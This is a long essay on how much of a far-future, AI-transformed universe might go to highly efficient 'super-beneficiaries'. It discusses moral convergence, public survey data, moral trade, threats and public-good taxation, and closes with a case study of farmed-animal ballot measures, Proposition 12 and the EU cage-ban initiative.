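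Advice from superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) could speed up moral reflection. The AI could point out the factual mistakes and bad reasoning behind many moral disagreements. It could also simulate a person reflecting for millions of years, billions of times over, from different starting points. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this would lead people to agree. More reflection could move their views further apart, just as two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are close after ten metres but far apart after 100 miles. OscarD modelled reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time. On that model, a million times as much reflection would leave their views, on average, a thousand times as far apart.

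Many people would not want the advice anyway. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice rather than whether it is wrong. Someone may buy their partner a birthday present even if they suspect that endless ethical reflection would lead them to spend the money on strangers. People could ignore an adviser who recommended giving most of the universe to unfamiliar beings at least as easily.

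A better argument is that with enough wealth, even people who care only weakly about others would give away nearly all of it. Suppose someone who spends *c* on themselves and gives away *g* gets ln(*c*) + *ag* in satisfaction, where *a* measures how much they care about others. They do best by spending 1/*a* on themselves and giving away the rest. If 1/*a* is $1 million, a person with $1 billion gives away 99.9% of it.

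But the same reasoning applies to any desire that doesn't fade as it is satisfied, including selfish ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention people who might want endless copies of themselves, ever more shrines to themselves, or more galactic-scale artworks than a rival. If such a desire adds *b* for each unit spent, and *b* is greater than *a*, the person gives nothing away, however rich they become.

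How much today's billionaires give is weak evidence of how strongly people would favour altruistic desires over their other desires. Billionaires own about $16 trillion. At a real return of 5%, they could spend $800 billion a year without reducing their capital, but they give about $50 billion a year to charity, or 6% of that amount. The 6% excludes whatever they intend to leave to charity when they die, and people millions of times richer might behave differently. Still, if everyone gave away 6% of their part of the accessible universe, about 1.2 billion galaxies would go to good causes, though super-beneficiaries would be only one of many causes.

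Altruists might also gain control of resources by being patient. People who care about future generations may save more and have more children, so their share of wealth and population could grow without their persuading anyone. But if altruists started with 1% of all wealth and earned 5% a year while everyone else's wealth grew at 4%, they would need about 480 years to own half. Patience also wouldn't favor altruists alone, since an immortal egoist or a committed ideologue would have just as much reason to save.

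### Convergence with and without moral facts

Moorhouse and MacAskill also give a general argument against expecting most people to converge on the right values. They start from the question of whether moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks or wants.

If moral questions have true answers, as moral realists believe, people who reason well have something to agree on. But the truth could be far from what anyone wants, and most people might find it very strange. Some philosophers think that anyone who holds a moral belief has some motivation to act on it. If so, people who suspect that the truth would require them to give up a lot have a reason not to learn it, much as people dislike lectures about how much they should give to charity. Other philosophers think that someone can hold a moral belief without any motivation to act on it. Everyone might then accept that super-beneficiaries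 should have most of the universe and still not hand it over, just as many people believe they ought to give more to charity but don't.

If there are no such facts, what is right for each person may depend on what that person would want after ideal reflection. Motivating people to do what is right is then less of a problem, but there is little reason to expect different people to want the same thing. Ethics has many "free parameters", questions that a general theory leaves open. Two people who become classical utilitarians still have to agree on what pleasure is, what sizes and types of brain or computer produce it most efficiently, and which of a vast range of possible experiences is best. If they disagree, each may regard the other's galaxies as almost wasted, even though each has filled their own with beings they consider super-beneficiaries.

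People who are not utilitarians have more questions to settle, such as how much knowledge or friendship is worth compared with pleasure. People must also choose how to reflect, including how much weight to give intuitions and how far to let an argument move them from their starting point. Suppose there were only ten such questions, each with two equally likely answers. Two people who answered independently would agree on all ten about once in a thousand times. But real people don't answer independently, and a partial match might preserve much of the value. The argument is therefore strongest against views on which a small error loses nearly all the value.

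Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a shared human nature isn't enough to make people agree so precisely. If people do agree, the cause is probably something outside human nature, such as better arguments for the correct view or a feature of good experiences that makes their value apparent. Aliens and AIs might then agree as well.

Carl Shulman drew a more hopeful lesson in a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025; "finm" is Moorhouse's username). He argued that if the value of the future is the product of many factors, and people get most of them wrong, then fixing one still leaves the future far from the best. More is at stake in worlds where better knowledge, better bargaining and greater wealth reliably lead people to get things right, so it is more important to protect those worlds from disasters, such as a permanent dictatorship run on a whim. MacAskill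 replied that this depends on the number of factors. If there are five and each is at half its maximum, the future has about 3% of its possible value, and perfecting one factor raises this to 6%. If there are a hundred such factors, the future would still have almost none of its possible value after one was perfected.

Shulman's reply is about where effort does the most good, and it doesn't make agreement more likely. Moorhouse and MacAskill similarly argue that altruists should act mainly as if broad agreement were possible, because their efforts would achieve more in that case than they could by seeking power for themselves.

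### What the public thinks about adding happy beings

Surveys give some idea of how the public views creating happy people. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants, who on average thought it good to create a new happy person and bad to create a new unhappy one. Few people seem to share Narveson's view that creating happy people is morally neutral. In an earlier survey by the economist Spears, which the paper describes, only 15% thought that a couple deciding whether to have a child should consider the chance that the child's life would be miserable but not the chance that it would be happy.

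People are less enthusiastic about large populations. In another of Spears's studies, 46% thought that a larger population with excellent lives was better than a smaller one, and 35% said the same when the lives were merely good. Participants' comments suggested they were worried about overpopulation, which would matter less in empty galaxies.

Participants also required much more happiness than suffering. Caviola and colleagues asked 474 Americans about existing worlds in which people were either as happy as someone falling in love or as unhappy as someone under torture. When the question was about the mix of people, the average participant wanted about 76% of them to be happy before judging it better for the world to exist than not. Torture may simply be worse than falling in love is good, so a second experiment used a scale from −100 to +100, with zero as neutral:

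| Happy people | Unhappy people | Share who must be happy, average answer | Share needed for total welfare above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| +100 | −100 | 72% | 50% |
| +1 | −1 | 65% | 50% |
| +1 | −100 | 82% | 99% |
| +100 | −1 | 62% | 1% |

The last row matters most for super-beneficiaries. If one happy person's welfare outweighs the suffering of a hundred others, total welfare is positive when only about 1% of people are happy, but participants still wanted 62% to be happy. They seem to have paid much more attention to how many people were happy than to how happy those people were. Advocates may therefore find it hard to persuade the public that a being with a hundred times as much welfare should count a hundred times as much.

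Participants valued both higher total welfare and a higher average, and super-beneficiaries would raise both. But their concern for the average also led them, oddly, to prefer adding suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers suffered slightly less than those already there. One commenter on *The psychology of population ethics* found the public's views inconsistent and questioned whether philosophers should move towards them. Caviola and colleagues found that people gave more weight to the total when prompted to reflect.

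MacAskill has said that the public is as positive about creating happy people as it is negative about creating unhappy ones. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* objects that this is accurate for only one question in the survey. People appear much more cautious when they have to act. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, participants wanted about 100 happy people for every unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world. Settling a galaxy is more like pressing that button than like judging a world that already exists. Advocates would probably have to show that almost none of the new beings would suffer, and then persuade people who approve of the idea to give something up for it.

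### How a minority could buy distant galaxies

A minority may not need to persuade the majority if it can offer something in return. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. In its example, Victoria cares most about animal suffering and Paul cares most about poverty. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. Neither would have made the sacrifice without the deal, and both think it makes the world better.

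Even direct opponents can trade. For example, if Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a group that opposes gun control and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that supports it, their gifts would roughly cancel out. They could instead agree to give all $2,000 to a charity they both like, such as Oxfam. In the 2000 American presidential election, websites helped thousands of people offer similar trades with their votes. A supporter of the third-party candidate Ralph Nader in a closely fought state could vote for Al Gore in exchange for a Gore supporter in a safe state voting for Nader. A court later ruled that honest swaps without payment were lawful. Repledge, a site for cancelling out donations to opposing parties, closed before anyone could use it, probably because of unresolved questions about election law.

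Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the idea to galaxies. Suppose most people want what Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) calls a common-sense utopia, with about a hundred billion free and wonderfully happy people living on a restored Earth or, if they choose, beyond it. A smaller group wants as much welfare as possible. If the majority took the Milky Way and the minority took all the other accessible galaxies, both would get nearly everything they wanted. *Stratified Utopia* proposes a similar division. Groups could also trade because they differ in how patient they are, how much risk they accept, or whether they want habitable planets or matter of any kind.

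A majority that doesn't care about super-beneficiaries could still accept such a deal, because it only has to let other people pursue values it doesn't share. Shulman notes in *All of CarlShulman's Comments + Replies* that ordinary morality includes many norms for living alongside people who want different outcomes, and that most forms of utilitarianism ignore these norms. A group known for following them would also be a safer trading partner.

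Ord thought lack of trust was the main practical obstacle. Each side needs to know that the other is keeping its promise, which might be impossible to check if the promise is about distant galaxies. Each also needs to know that the other wouldn't have done the same thing for nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to write contracts that nobody can break and to find deals at very low cost. Such contracts would help with the first problem, but they can't prove what someone would have done without them. People who had never wanted a distant galaxy might claim to want one so that altruists would pay them to give it up.

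To estimate how much altruists could buy, Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if 1 in *N* people are altruists when the bargaining happens, altruists will make up about 10 in *N* of the people whose preferences are roughly linear in resources. If all altruists have linear preferences, this implies that about a tenth of the population has linear preferences of some kind.

Suppose *N* is 1,000 and everyone starts with an equal share of the universe. The 90% of people with satiable preferences sell their distant galaxies cheaply, and the other 10% buy them. Altruists are 1% of the buyers, so they get about 1% of the distant galaxies, or 200 million. That is ten times their original share, but about a hundredth of what super-beneficiaries would get under policy C. If the altruists split evenly into five groups with different ideas of what is best, each group gets 0.2%. If wealth and reflection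 gave half the population linear preferences instead of a tenth, all the altruists together would get only 0.2%.

The altruists would own these galaxies and could later use them for something else, unless the contract also bound them as buyers. Outsiders could object too. *No Easy Eutopia* points out that some environmentalists, and some people who care most about suffering, would want most of the universe left as a nature reserve.

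### When trade fails

Trade works much better between people who want different things than between people who want the same thing for different purposes. If one group wants every galaxy full of its own descendants and another wants every galaxy full of super-beneficiaries, each loses in proportion to the galaxies it gives up. Moorhouse and MacAskill think similar values can make trade harder. Two people who both care about worship but follow different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

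Some rivals could agree on a "hybrid good", which uses the same resources to serve both sides' values. A group that values pleasure and a group that values wisdom might create beings who are both blissful and wise. A sect that wanted galaxies full of believers might accept super-beneficiaries who shared its faith. But if each side's ideal is very specific, a hybrid will be a poor version of both.

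Concentrated power is another danger. If 1 person in 1,000 is an altruist and ten people chosen at random control everything, the chance that any of them is an altruist is only about 1%. If a million people share control, about a thousand of them will be altruists. As OscarD pointed out, the altruists' average share of power is 0.1% in both cases, so concentration makes things worse only if altruists' first bit of power achieves more than later bits. Trade can make the first bit achieve more, because a small group can buy a lot of what nobody else wants. OscarD added that people who seek power probably have worse values than average.

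When trade offers little, MacAskill is less sure that dispersed power is better. In the discussion of *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (MacAskill, 2025), he wrote that if value is linear, a real chance of a near-best outcome can be better than a guarantee of an acceptable one. The risk that an autocrat will choose badly is then a weaker argument against autocracy, at least outside the solar system. He said he felt torn and shares the usual preference for liberal, decentralised government. Someone who hopes to secure a modest share for super-beneficiaries through trade has more reason to fear autocracy than someone willing to gamble on getting everything.

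Even when many people share power, a majority can forbid what a minority values most. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to the ban on MDMA and psychedelic drugs in most rich countries, which a hedonist might see as a ban on the best experiences money can buy. A majority that found super-beneficiaries unnatural, or feared they would have stronger claims than humans, could ban their creation everywhere, even in galaxies that altruists owned.

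The terms also depend on when people bargain. Suppose someone values a comfortable life at 100 and the whole remaining universe at 1, with any fraction of it worth proportionally less. An altruist cares only about the remaining universe. In Nash bargaining, a standard model from game theory, the parties choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains over what they would have without a deal.

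If the first person has nothing yet and a comfortable life takes almost no resources, a deal that gives them that life and a fraction *x* of the universe has a product of (100 + *x*)(1 − *x*). This is highest when *x* is zero, so the altruist gets practically everything. If the first person is already comfortable, the product is *x*(1 − *x*), and each side gets half. Altruists would therefore do best to bargain before everyone is rich. But the technology that could make contracts unbreakable may also be what makes everyone rich, so an early deal would give altruists better terms but be easier to break.

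### Threats

In a fair trade, neither side ends up worse off than if the other had never existed. In a threat, one party promises to do something the other considers terrible unless the other hands over resources, so the victim ends up worse off whether or not they give in. Perverse incentives can arise even without open threats. Ord noted that someone who didn't care about animals might start eating meat in the hope that others would pay them to stop.

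Advocates of super-beneficiaries would be easy targets for threats to make dolorium. They might also be less willing than other groups to make threats themselves. They could therefore lose most of their resources through extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

Threats that people do carry out could be much worse. Suppose super-beneficiaries get 1% of all resources, carrying out threats uses 0.1%, and everything else adds almost no value. If a unit of resources spent on causing suffering does ten times as much harm as a unit spent on super-beneficiaries does good, the harm cancels out the good. If the ratio is higher, the future is worse than an empty universe. The ratio might be higher than ten, either because suffering matters more than happiness or because it takes fewer resources to produce.

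Some views are far more sensitive to bad uses of resources. They put separate upper limits on how much the good and the bad in the universe can count. MacAskill and finm calculate that, on one natural version, the future would fall short of half its possible value if even one part in 10²² of its resources went towards bad things.

Moorhouse and MacAskill say that they haven't studied threats in depth. Little has been published on the subject, partly because learning about threats can make people more likely to use them. MacAskill says that the hope of agreement and trade puts the future's expected value comfortably above 1%, but this leaves out the risk of astronomical suffering, which he calls a big caveat. He and Moorhouse think that preventing threats would be worth giving up a lot. But they aren't sure that different groups would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them, or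 that such a system would last. Groups that expected to gain from threats would have a reason to oppose it.

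## Taxing everyone for a good that each values a little

A committed minority can buy only what other people are willing to sell. A tax could raise far more, and it might not need a committed minority. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes how people who care mostly about themselves could still agree to spend nearly everything they own on something they all value slightly. If they all placed some value on the welfare of super-beneficiaries, they could agree to fund it.

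A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, but which each would rather have others pay for. The free-market economist Milton Friedman described the idea before it had this name. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), he wrote that he was distressed by poverty and would benefit from its relief equally whoever paid for it. People might therefore all be willing to give if everyone else did, but unwilling to give as much without that assurance. Friedman accepted this, with some regret, as a reason for government to act.

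The name comes from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who imagined a kingdom with a million peasants and a thousand nobles. Each noble earns as much as 10,000 peasants and cares as much about themselves as about all the peasants together. If welfare is logarithmic in income, a coin is worth 10,000 times as much to a peasant as to a noble, but the noble cares a million times less about any one peasant than about themselves. So by the noble's own standards, giving a coin away does only a hundredth as much good as keeping it. But a tax that takes a coin from every noble does a thousand times as much good as a single gift, or ten times as much as a noble gets from keeping their own coin. Nobles who would never give to the poor could therefore all vote for the tax. Christiano was replying to the libertarian David Friedman, who thought donations could feed the hungry just as well as taxes.

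### When joint funding pays

Forethought's model applies the same reasoning to galaxies. Each person owns one galaxy and can fill it with simulations of themselves or with "consensium", which means whatever best satisfies the values everyone shares. Consensium could be hedonium, for example, or civilisations of happy, flourishing people. Everyone values consensium and simulations of themselves linearly, and places no value on simulations of other people.

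Suppose *N* people have one unit of resources each, and each values a unit of consensium at 1/*k* of a unit of their own simulations. Someone who spends their unit on simulations gets a value of 1, but they would get only 1/*k* from spending it on consensium, so nobody funds consensium alone. If all *N* people spend their units on consensium, each person values all *N* units and gets *N*/*k*. Everyone is therefore better off with joint funding when *N* is greater than *k*.

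| Number of payers (*N*) | How many times more they value their own simulations (*k*) | *N*/*k* | Result of joint funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,000 | 1,000 | Everyone gains a thousandfold |
| 10 billion | 5 billion | 2 | Everyone's value doubles |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 0.001 | Everyone would lose 99.9%, so they don't do it |

Forethought works through the middle case in more detail by adding basic goods, such as food and shelter, which matter less the more of them a person has. In its example, ten billion people share $100 trillion, or $10,000 each. Someone who spends *x* dollars on basics and *y* on simulations, in a world that spends *g* on consensium, gets a utility of √*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10⁻¹²)*g*.

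People acting alone each spend $400 on basics, because beyond that another dollar of basics adds less to their score than the 0.025 they would get from a dollar of simulations. They spend the other $9,600 on simulations and nothing on consensium. If they act together, everyone else matches each dollar that a person spends on consensium, which raises $10 billion. That much consensium is worth 0.05 to each person, twice as much as a dollar of simulations. Each person now spends $100 on basics and $9,900 on consensium, which gets $99 trillion in total. Each person's score rises from 260 to 505.

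The switch is sudden, so if these people valued their own simulations 11 billion times as much as consensium, instead of 5 billion times, consensium would get nothing. Nobody knows the real ratio. Forethought finds ratios of a few thousand or a few million quite plausible and ratios as high as a few billion somewhat plausible, so funding consensium might take anywhere from thousands to billions of taxpayers.

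### Why people would not pay voluntarily

Everyone has a reason to drop out of joint funding. In the first case in the table, a person who drops out gets 1 from their own simulations and loses only a thousandth from the missing unit of consensium, so they end up with about 1,001 instead of 1,000. Each of the million people gains by dropping out, whatever the others do, but if they all drop out they end up with 1 each.

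Lighthouse builders may once have avoided this problem by charging harbour fees, since only ships that paid to enter a harbour got the full benefit of the light. That doesn't work for distant super-beneficiaries, because once they exist, everyone who wanted them to exist has what they wanted, whether or not they paid.

Forethought at first hoped that superintelligent AI would solve the problem with contracts, but now doubts it. An assurance contract commits people to pay only if enough others sign. If the contract requires everyone's signature, no one can free-ride, but a single refusal voids the contract. Even if each of a million people were 99.999% likely to sign, the chance that all of them would sign is about 1 in 20,000.

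A contract that needs only 90% of people to sign can survive some refusals, but each person may then refuse in the hope that enough others will sign. Forethought models a thousand people who each value consensium 1% as much as their own simulations. In equilibrium, each signs with about 89.5% probability, and the contract succeeds about a third of the time. Larger gains make success more likely. With 100 million people who value consensium 0.1% as much as their simulations, the contract succeeds 99% of the time. But if they value it only 0.001% as much, it almost never gets enough signatures, even though success would give each signatory $900 of benefit for every $1 they contribute.

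Other designs have similar faults. A dominant assurance contract also pays the signatories a little if it fails, but people free-ride because they expect it to succeed. Quadratic funding attracts donors by matching their gifts, but someone has to supply the matching money. Forethought cites a proof by Saijo and Yamato that, for some kinds of one-shot scheme, no voluntary design can guarantee that everyone contributes. Schemes with several rounds, in which people can see who has paid so far, might do better, but Forethought has spent less time looking for them.

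Advanced technology might make free-riding easier. If people expect someone to offer such a contract, they could alter their own minds to stop caring about consensium. The organiser would then leave them out, and they would keep their money. The organiser could promise in advance to include everyone who had ever cared, but people might alter themselves before the promise was made, and if everyone did, nobody would be left who wanted the good.

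Social norms are the other voluntary option. Friedman thought public pressure could be enough in small communities but much less so in large, impersonal ones. Forethought agrees, and suggests it might work for groups of hundreds or thousands. Groups of that size would be enough only if people cared quite a lot about consensium. Norms also develop unplanned, so people may end up paying for something else, and norms are hard to renegotiate.

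### Taxes and widely shared power

Forethought therefore prefers a government that can tax everyone, with control over spending spread widely. It warns against futures in which individuals fully control their own resources, or millions of independent states cannot make each other contribute.

A single ruler has nobody to share the cost with. In the model, *N* is 1, so the ruler spends $400 on basics and the remaining roughly $100 trillion on simulations. The same problem arises to a lesser degree when a few people own most of the resources. If someone owns a fraction *s* of everything, a proportional tax raises 1/*s* dollars for each dollar they pay. Someone who owns a thousandth of everything would support the tax only if *k* were below 1,000, even with ten billion other taxpayers.

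Unlike the earlier argument that a larger group of rulers is more likely to include an altruist, this one doesn't require any strong altruists, because the gain comes from sharing the cost.

But spreading resources among more people can leave less for consensium if people's private wants can be fully satisfied. Suppose each person wants one galaxy for themselves and would give any others to consensium. A ruler who owned all 20 billion accessible galaxies would keep one and give away the rest. If ten billion people owned two each, they would keep half of the total, unless they thought joint funding was worth giving up their last galaxy. For some other kinds of diminishing returns, such as square-root returns, Forethought finds that consensium gets the most from many people who coordinate, less from a single ruler, and the least from many people who don't coordinate. Spreading power without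 a way to tax could therefore be worse than not spreading it.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, add an argument from selectorate theory, a model in which leaders spend public money on whatever keeps them in power. A leader who needs only a few supporters can tax everyone else and pay those few generously, but one who needs half the electorate can't afford to, so the cheapest way to win is to provide goods that everyone can enjoy at once. In Forethought's terms, a dollar divided among *W* supporters gives each of them 1/*W* of a dollar, while a dollar spent on consensium is worth 1/*k* of a dollar to each. The leader should therefore choose consensium if *W* is greater than *k*.

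However, a leader who needs many supporters could also offer them roads, education or new technology, the kinds of public good Goldstein and Salib have in mind. Voters benefit from these personally, so a dollar spent on them is probably worth far more to each voter than a dollar spent in a distant galaxy. Under selectorate theory, leaders would therefore have reason to fund super-beneficiaries only once voters have little use for more of these ordinary public goods.

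Voters could also change their minds. Goldstein and Salib consider it a strength of democracy that every policy is provisional, because this lets people correct their mistakes. But a later majority could also cancel the tax and take back from super-beneficiaries any galaxies still within its reach.

Forethought also considers a way to fund consensium without a government. Some philosophers think that your choice is evidence about what similar agents choose elsewhere, even in places you can never affect. If the universe or multiverse contains enormous numbers of such agents, giving a dollar to consensium is evidence that they all give too. This would remove the temptation to free-ride and could persuade even a dictator to give, since each dollar might correspond to more than 10³⁰ dollars of consensium. But this works only for people who accept this view of decisions and think their choices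 are correlated with those of distant agents.

### Where the result fails

The model assumes that people buy more of a good when it becomes cheaper. Charity today doesn't seem to work like that, since people who learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they thought rarely give a much larger share of their income. Forethought suggests that they may reserve fixed shares of their budget for themselves and for others, as if two parts of the same person had struck a bargain. In that case, if everyone is willing to give 2%, consensium gets 2%, whether one person or ten billion people own the galaxies and whether or not they coordinate.

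Joint funding also needs some overlap in values, since people who agree on nothing have no shared good to fund. They don't need a tax if they agree on everything. If only some people share a goal, they can still gain by funding it together, but a general tax would force others to pay for something they don't want.

A more serious problem for super-beneficiaries is that people may also share other goals and prefer one of those. Forethought gives the example of a nationalist who values a unit of benefit to their nation at 1/100 of a unit of their own simulations, and a unit of consensium at 1/10,000. If a billion of the world's ten billion people belong to the same national movement, joining with them multiplies the value of the nationalist's contribution by 10 million. Joining with the whole world multiplies it by only 1 million, so the nationalist prefers the smaller group.

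People may agree to fund something other than super-beneficiary welfare. Forethought notes that they might especially value minds like their own and spend the money on happy humans, even if other minds could get more joy or fulfilment from the same resources. Adding taxpayers wouldn't change this choice, because it would reduce each person's cost for both goods by the same factor. If voters value a galaxy of happy humans ten times as much as a galaxy of super-beneficiaries, they will choose the humans whether there are a thousand voters or ten billion. Super-beneficiaries' efficiency would help them only if voters cared about the amount of welfare. Participants in Caviola and colleagues' experiments did prefer populations with more total welfare, but they were comparing groups of humans.

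### Mild approval from many people

If the model is right, advocates should worry less about how strongly people care and more about how many care at all. Compare two populations of a million. In the first, a thousand people value super-beneficiaries as much as their own simulations and everyone else is indifferent. In the second, everyone values super-beneficiaries a thousandth as much as their own simulations. The total value people place on a unit of super-beneficiary welfare is the same in both populations, but a tax would get a thousand votes in the first and could get a million in the second.

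There is some evidence that people mildly approve of protecting AI welfare, as well as of creating happy humans. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports that 43% of 765 members of the public agreed that society should protect the welfare of AI with subjective experience, while 32% disagreed. Slightly more, 49%, wanted society to protect the welfare of businesses and other organisations. It is also easier to agree to protect existing minds than to agree to create new ones and give them galaxies.

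People may vote more generously than they spend. Gailmard, Sandroni and Timothy Feddersen argued in 2009 that large elections favour the option that voters consider morally better. If a tax would cost someone $1,000 but their vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the result, voting for it has an expected cost of a hundredth of a cent, which even a slight pleasure in doing the right thing outweighs. But in an experiment, Morton and Tyran found only a slight moral bias, which did not grow with the size of the electorate. Some participants voted for what they thought was right, but a significant minority seemed to follow whichever side they expected to win, which could cancel out the effect of the moral votes.

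Even voters who want to do the right thing may not choose super-beneficiaries. In the 2025 survey, 91% wanted society to protect the environment, more than twice as many as wanted it to protect AI with experiences. Forethought mentions that people might share the goal of creating vast nature reserves in space, which would produce no value by Forethought's standards, or of punishing wrongdoers excessively, which would be harmful. It doesn't expect such goals to dominate, because most people's values are not directly opposed. Friedman worried instead that a majority would stop taxing itself to help others and start taxing an unwilling minority for its own benefit, and he saw no remedy except the voters' self-restraint.

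A tax is therefore a gamble for altruists who could otherwise trade. In the earlier example, altruists who made up one person in a thousand could buy about 1% of the distant galaxies. If a tax took 99% of everyone's galaxies for nature reserves, the altruists would be left with about 0.01% of the total. If that 99% went to super-beneficiaries instead, the super-beneficiaries would get nearly everything. Altruists who want the largest expected share for super-beneficiaries should prefer the tax if the chance that voters choose super-beneficiaries is above about 1%, as long as the alternatives are no worse than worthless. If voters might instead fill galaxies with punishment, the chance would have to be higher.

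## What voters and parties have done for farmed animals

A tax for super-beneficiaries would depend on people who mildly approve of it also voting for it. Farmed animals show how often that happens, because they are the largest group of beings under human control that have welfare but no political say. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, most of them chickens, and the number is still growing.

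Most people say they want farmed animals to have better lives. In a 2023 Eurobarometer survey, 84% of people in the European Union (EU) thought farmed animals in their country should be better protected. Farm Sanctuary's *Don't Let Factory Farms Silence Voters*, an American campaign page, reports that eight in ten voters support bans on cruel confinement in their own state, though it doesn't name the poll. Ballot measures are a better guide to what people would give up for these animals, which neither figure shows.

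### Six ballot measures

| Place and year | What the measure proposed | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 2016 | Ban the sale of eggs, veal and pork from tightly confined animals | 78% |
| California, 2018 | The same, with minimum floor space for each animal | 63% |
| Switzerland, 2022 | End intensive livestock farming within 25 years and apply the same standards to imports | 37% |
| Denver, 2024 | Ban slaughterhouses in the city | 36% |
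| Sonoma County, California, 2024 | Close large livestock farms within three years | 15% |
| Berkeley, California, 2024 | Ban large livestock farms in a city that had none | about 60% |

California's Proposition 12 bans the sale of eggs, veal and pork from animals kept in a cruel manner. *Remove Section 12006 and Rep. Gosar's Amendment # 16 from Farm Bill*, a campaign page, quotes the legal definition, which covers any confinement that stops an animal from "lying down, standing up, fully extending its limbs, or turning around freely". The law also requires at least 43 square feet for a veal calf and 24 for a pig, and cage-free housing for hens, according to Pacific Research Institute's *Farm Bill looks to save California, and everyone else, from Prop 12*, which is critical of the law.

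Those 24 square feet are for each breeding sow, and equal a square less than five feet on a side. The older crates measure about two feet by seven, according to the Center for Humane Economy's *Save Our Bacon Act an Assault on American Values* (2026), a fact sheet from a group that campaigns for the law. A sow now gets about 70% more floor space and can turn around. Proposition 12 doesn't cover chickens raised for meat, which make up the great majority of farmed land animals in the United States. The country slaughters more than nine billion of them a year.

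The Swiss proposal was much more demanding. It would have written the dignity of farmed animals into the constitution and required every farm to meet at least the 2018 standards of Bio Suisse, the main Swiss organic label. The government and parliament recommended rejecting it. Opponents argued that Switzerland already had some of the strictest animal welfare laws in the world and that food prices would rise. Only one canton, the city of Basel, voted in favour.

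A proposed ordinance on Denver's ballot would have closed the city's only slaughterhouse, a lamb plant with about 160 workers, at the start of 2026. It would also have required the city to give the workers priority for retraining. In a 2017 poll by the Sentience Institute, a research group, 47% of American adults said they supported a ban on slaughterhouses. Denver is more liberal than the country as a whole, but only 36% of its voters supported the ordinance.

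Price can't explain the Denver result, since residents could have kept buying lamb from elsewhere. The measures that failed would all have closed or transformed businesses, and the people who stood to lose were local and easy to identify. Sonoma County has a long history of dairy and poultry farming, and its voters rejected the ban on large farms by almost six to one. Berkeley, about an hour's drive away, had no farm to close, and its voters approved a similar ban on the same day. California imports nearly all its pork, so most of the pig farmers whom Proposition 12 affected couldn't vote on it.

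Six measures are too few to separate these explanations. Berkeley's voters are also unusually left-wing, and requiring bigger pens is more moderate than closing farms. But no measure in the table passed where it would have put a substantial local industry out of business.

### How Proposition 12 survived

More than 7.5 million Californians voted for Proposition 12, according to a letter from members of the state's congressional delegation. Opponents have spent most of the time since the vote trying to overturn the measure, which did not take full effect until January 2024, more than five years later.

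The National Pork Producers Council first challenged California's Proposition 12 in court, arguing that the state was in effect regulating farms in other states, which the Constitution leaves to Congress. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld the law by five votes to four. The Center for a Humane Economy counts 23 failed court challenges to Proposition 12 and similar laws. However, the Supreme Court noted that Congress could still override such laws, and the producers were already asking it to.

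In 2025 Representative Ashley Hinson introduced the Save Our Bacon Act, which would stop states from applying their animal confinement rules to meat produced elsewhere. Its supporters then put nearly identical wording into the House version of the farm bill, a package of agricultural law that Congress is supposed to renew every few years. The House passed that bill in April 2026 by 224 votes to 200. KFGO, a North Dakota radio station, carried an announcement from the producers' council that the bill contained all of its policy requests. California's Republican members and two of its Democrats voted for the whole package, according to the California Farm Bureau's *Farm Bill Debate Shifts to Senate Following House Passage* (2026).

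The Senate was harder to win over. The farm bill needed 60 of its 100 votes, so it could not pass without Democrats, and 182 House Democrats had already signed a letter against the override. Amundson and Block (2026), who lead a campaign against the act, report that the Senate's agriculture committee voted 12 to 11 for a version without it. SEJ's *Congress Forges Compromise To Get Farm Bill Near Finish Line* (2026) reports that negotiators from both chambers released a joint text on 6 December 2026 that also left it out. Congress had until 11 December to pass that text, according to Cameron's *Long-Awaited Farm Bill Deals Multiple Blows to China* (2026).

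So a law that 63% of voters had approved survived because of a narrow court majority and a Senate rule unrelated to animals. If the Senate decided such bills by simple majority, the producers might well have won. They can also try again in any later bill, so campaigners for the animals have to defeat every attempt.

Some companies now have a reason to defend Proposition 12, because they have paid to convert their barns and profit from selling to California. The Center for a Humane Economy says that two large pork companies, Clemens Food Group and Iowa Select Farms, oppose overturning the law, and that Tyson and Seaboard supply California even though they wanted it overturned. By the Center's figures, over 45% of American pork already comes from farms without gestation crates, about seven times the 6% that California and Massachusetts together buy. The producers' council may have fought the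 rule anyway because it feared that more states would follow.

### The European promise to end cages

The EU has no binding referendums, but a million citizens can formally ask the European Commission, which drafts EU law, to propose a measure. In 2018 the charity Compassion in World Farming launched one of these citizens' initiatives, End the Cage Age. It called for a ban on cages for hens, rabbits, quail, ducks and geese, crates for sows, and individual pens for calves (EUbusiness, 2021). About 1.4 million people signed.

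The European Parliament backed the citizens' initiative in June 2021, and on 30 June the Commission promised to propose a law by the end of 2023 that would phase out and finally prohibit cages for every animal the initiative listed. *A historic day for animal welfare in Europe* (Hutchinson, 2021) quotes the Commission's announcement that 1.4 million citizens had supported the initiative "and we listened". According to the European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026), this is the only citizens' initiative to have received a clear commitment to meet all its demands.

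The Commission had not made a proposal by the end of 2023. When the organisers asked for a new date, it replied in February 2024 that it still intended to act but needed more time to prepare and consult, particularly with farmers. The organisers sued, and at the hearing the Commission argued that its timeline had been indicative, not binding, as The Brussels Times' *Civil society against the Commission* reports.

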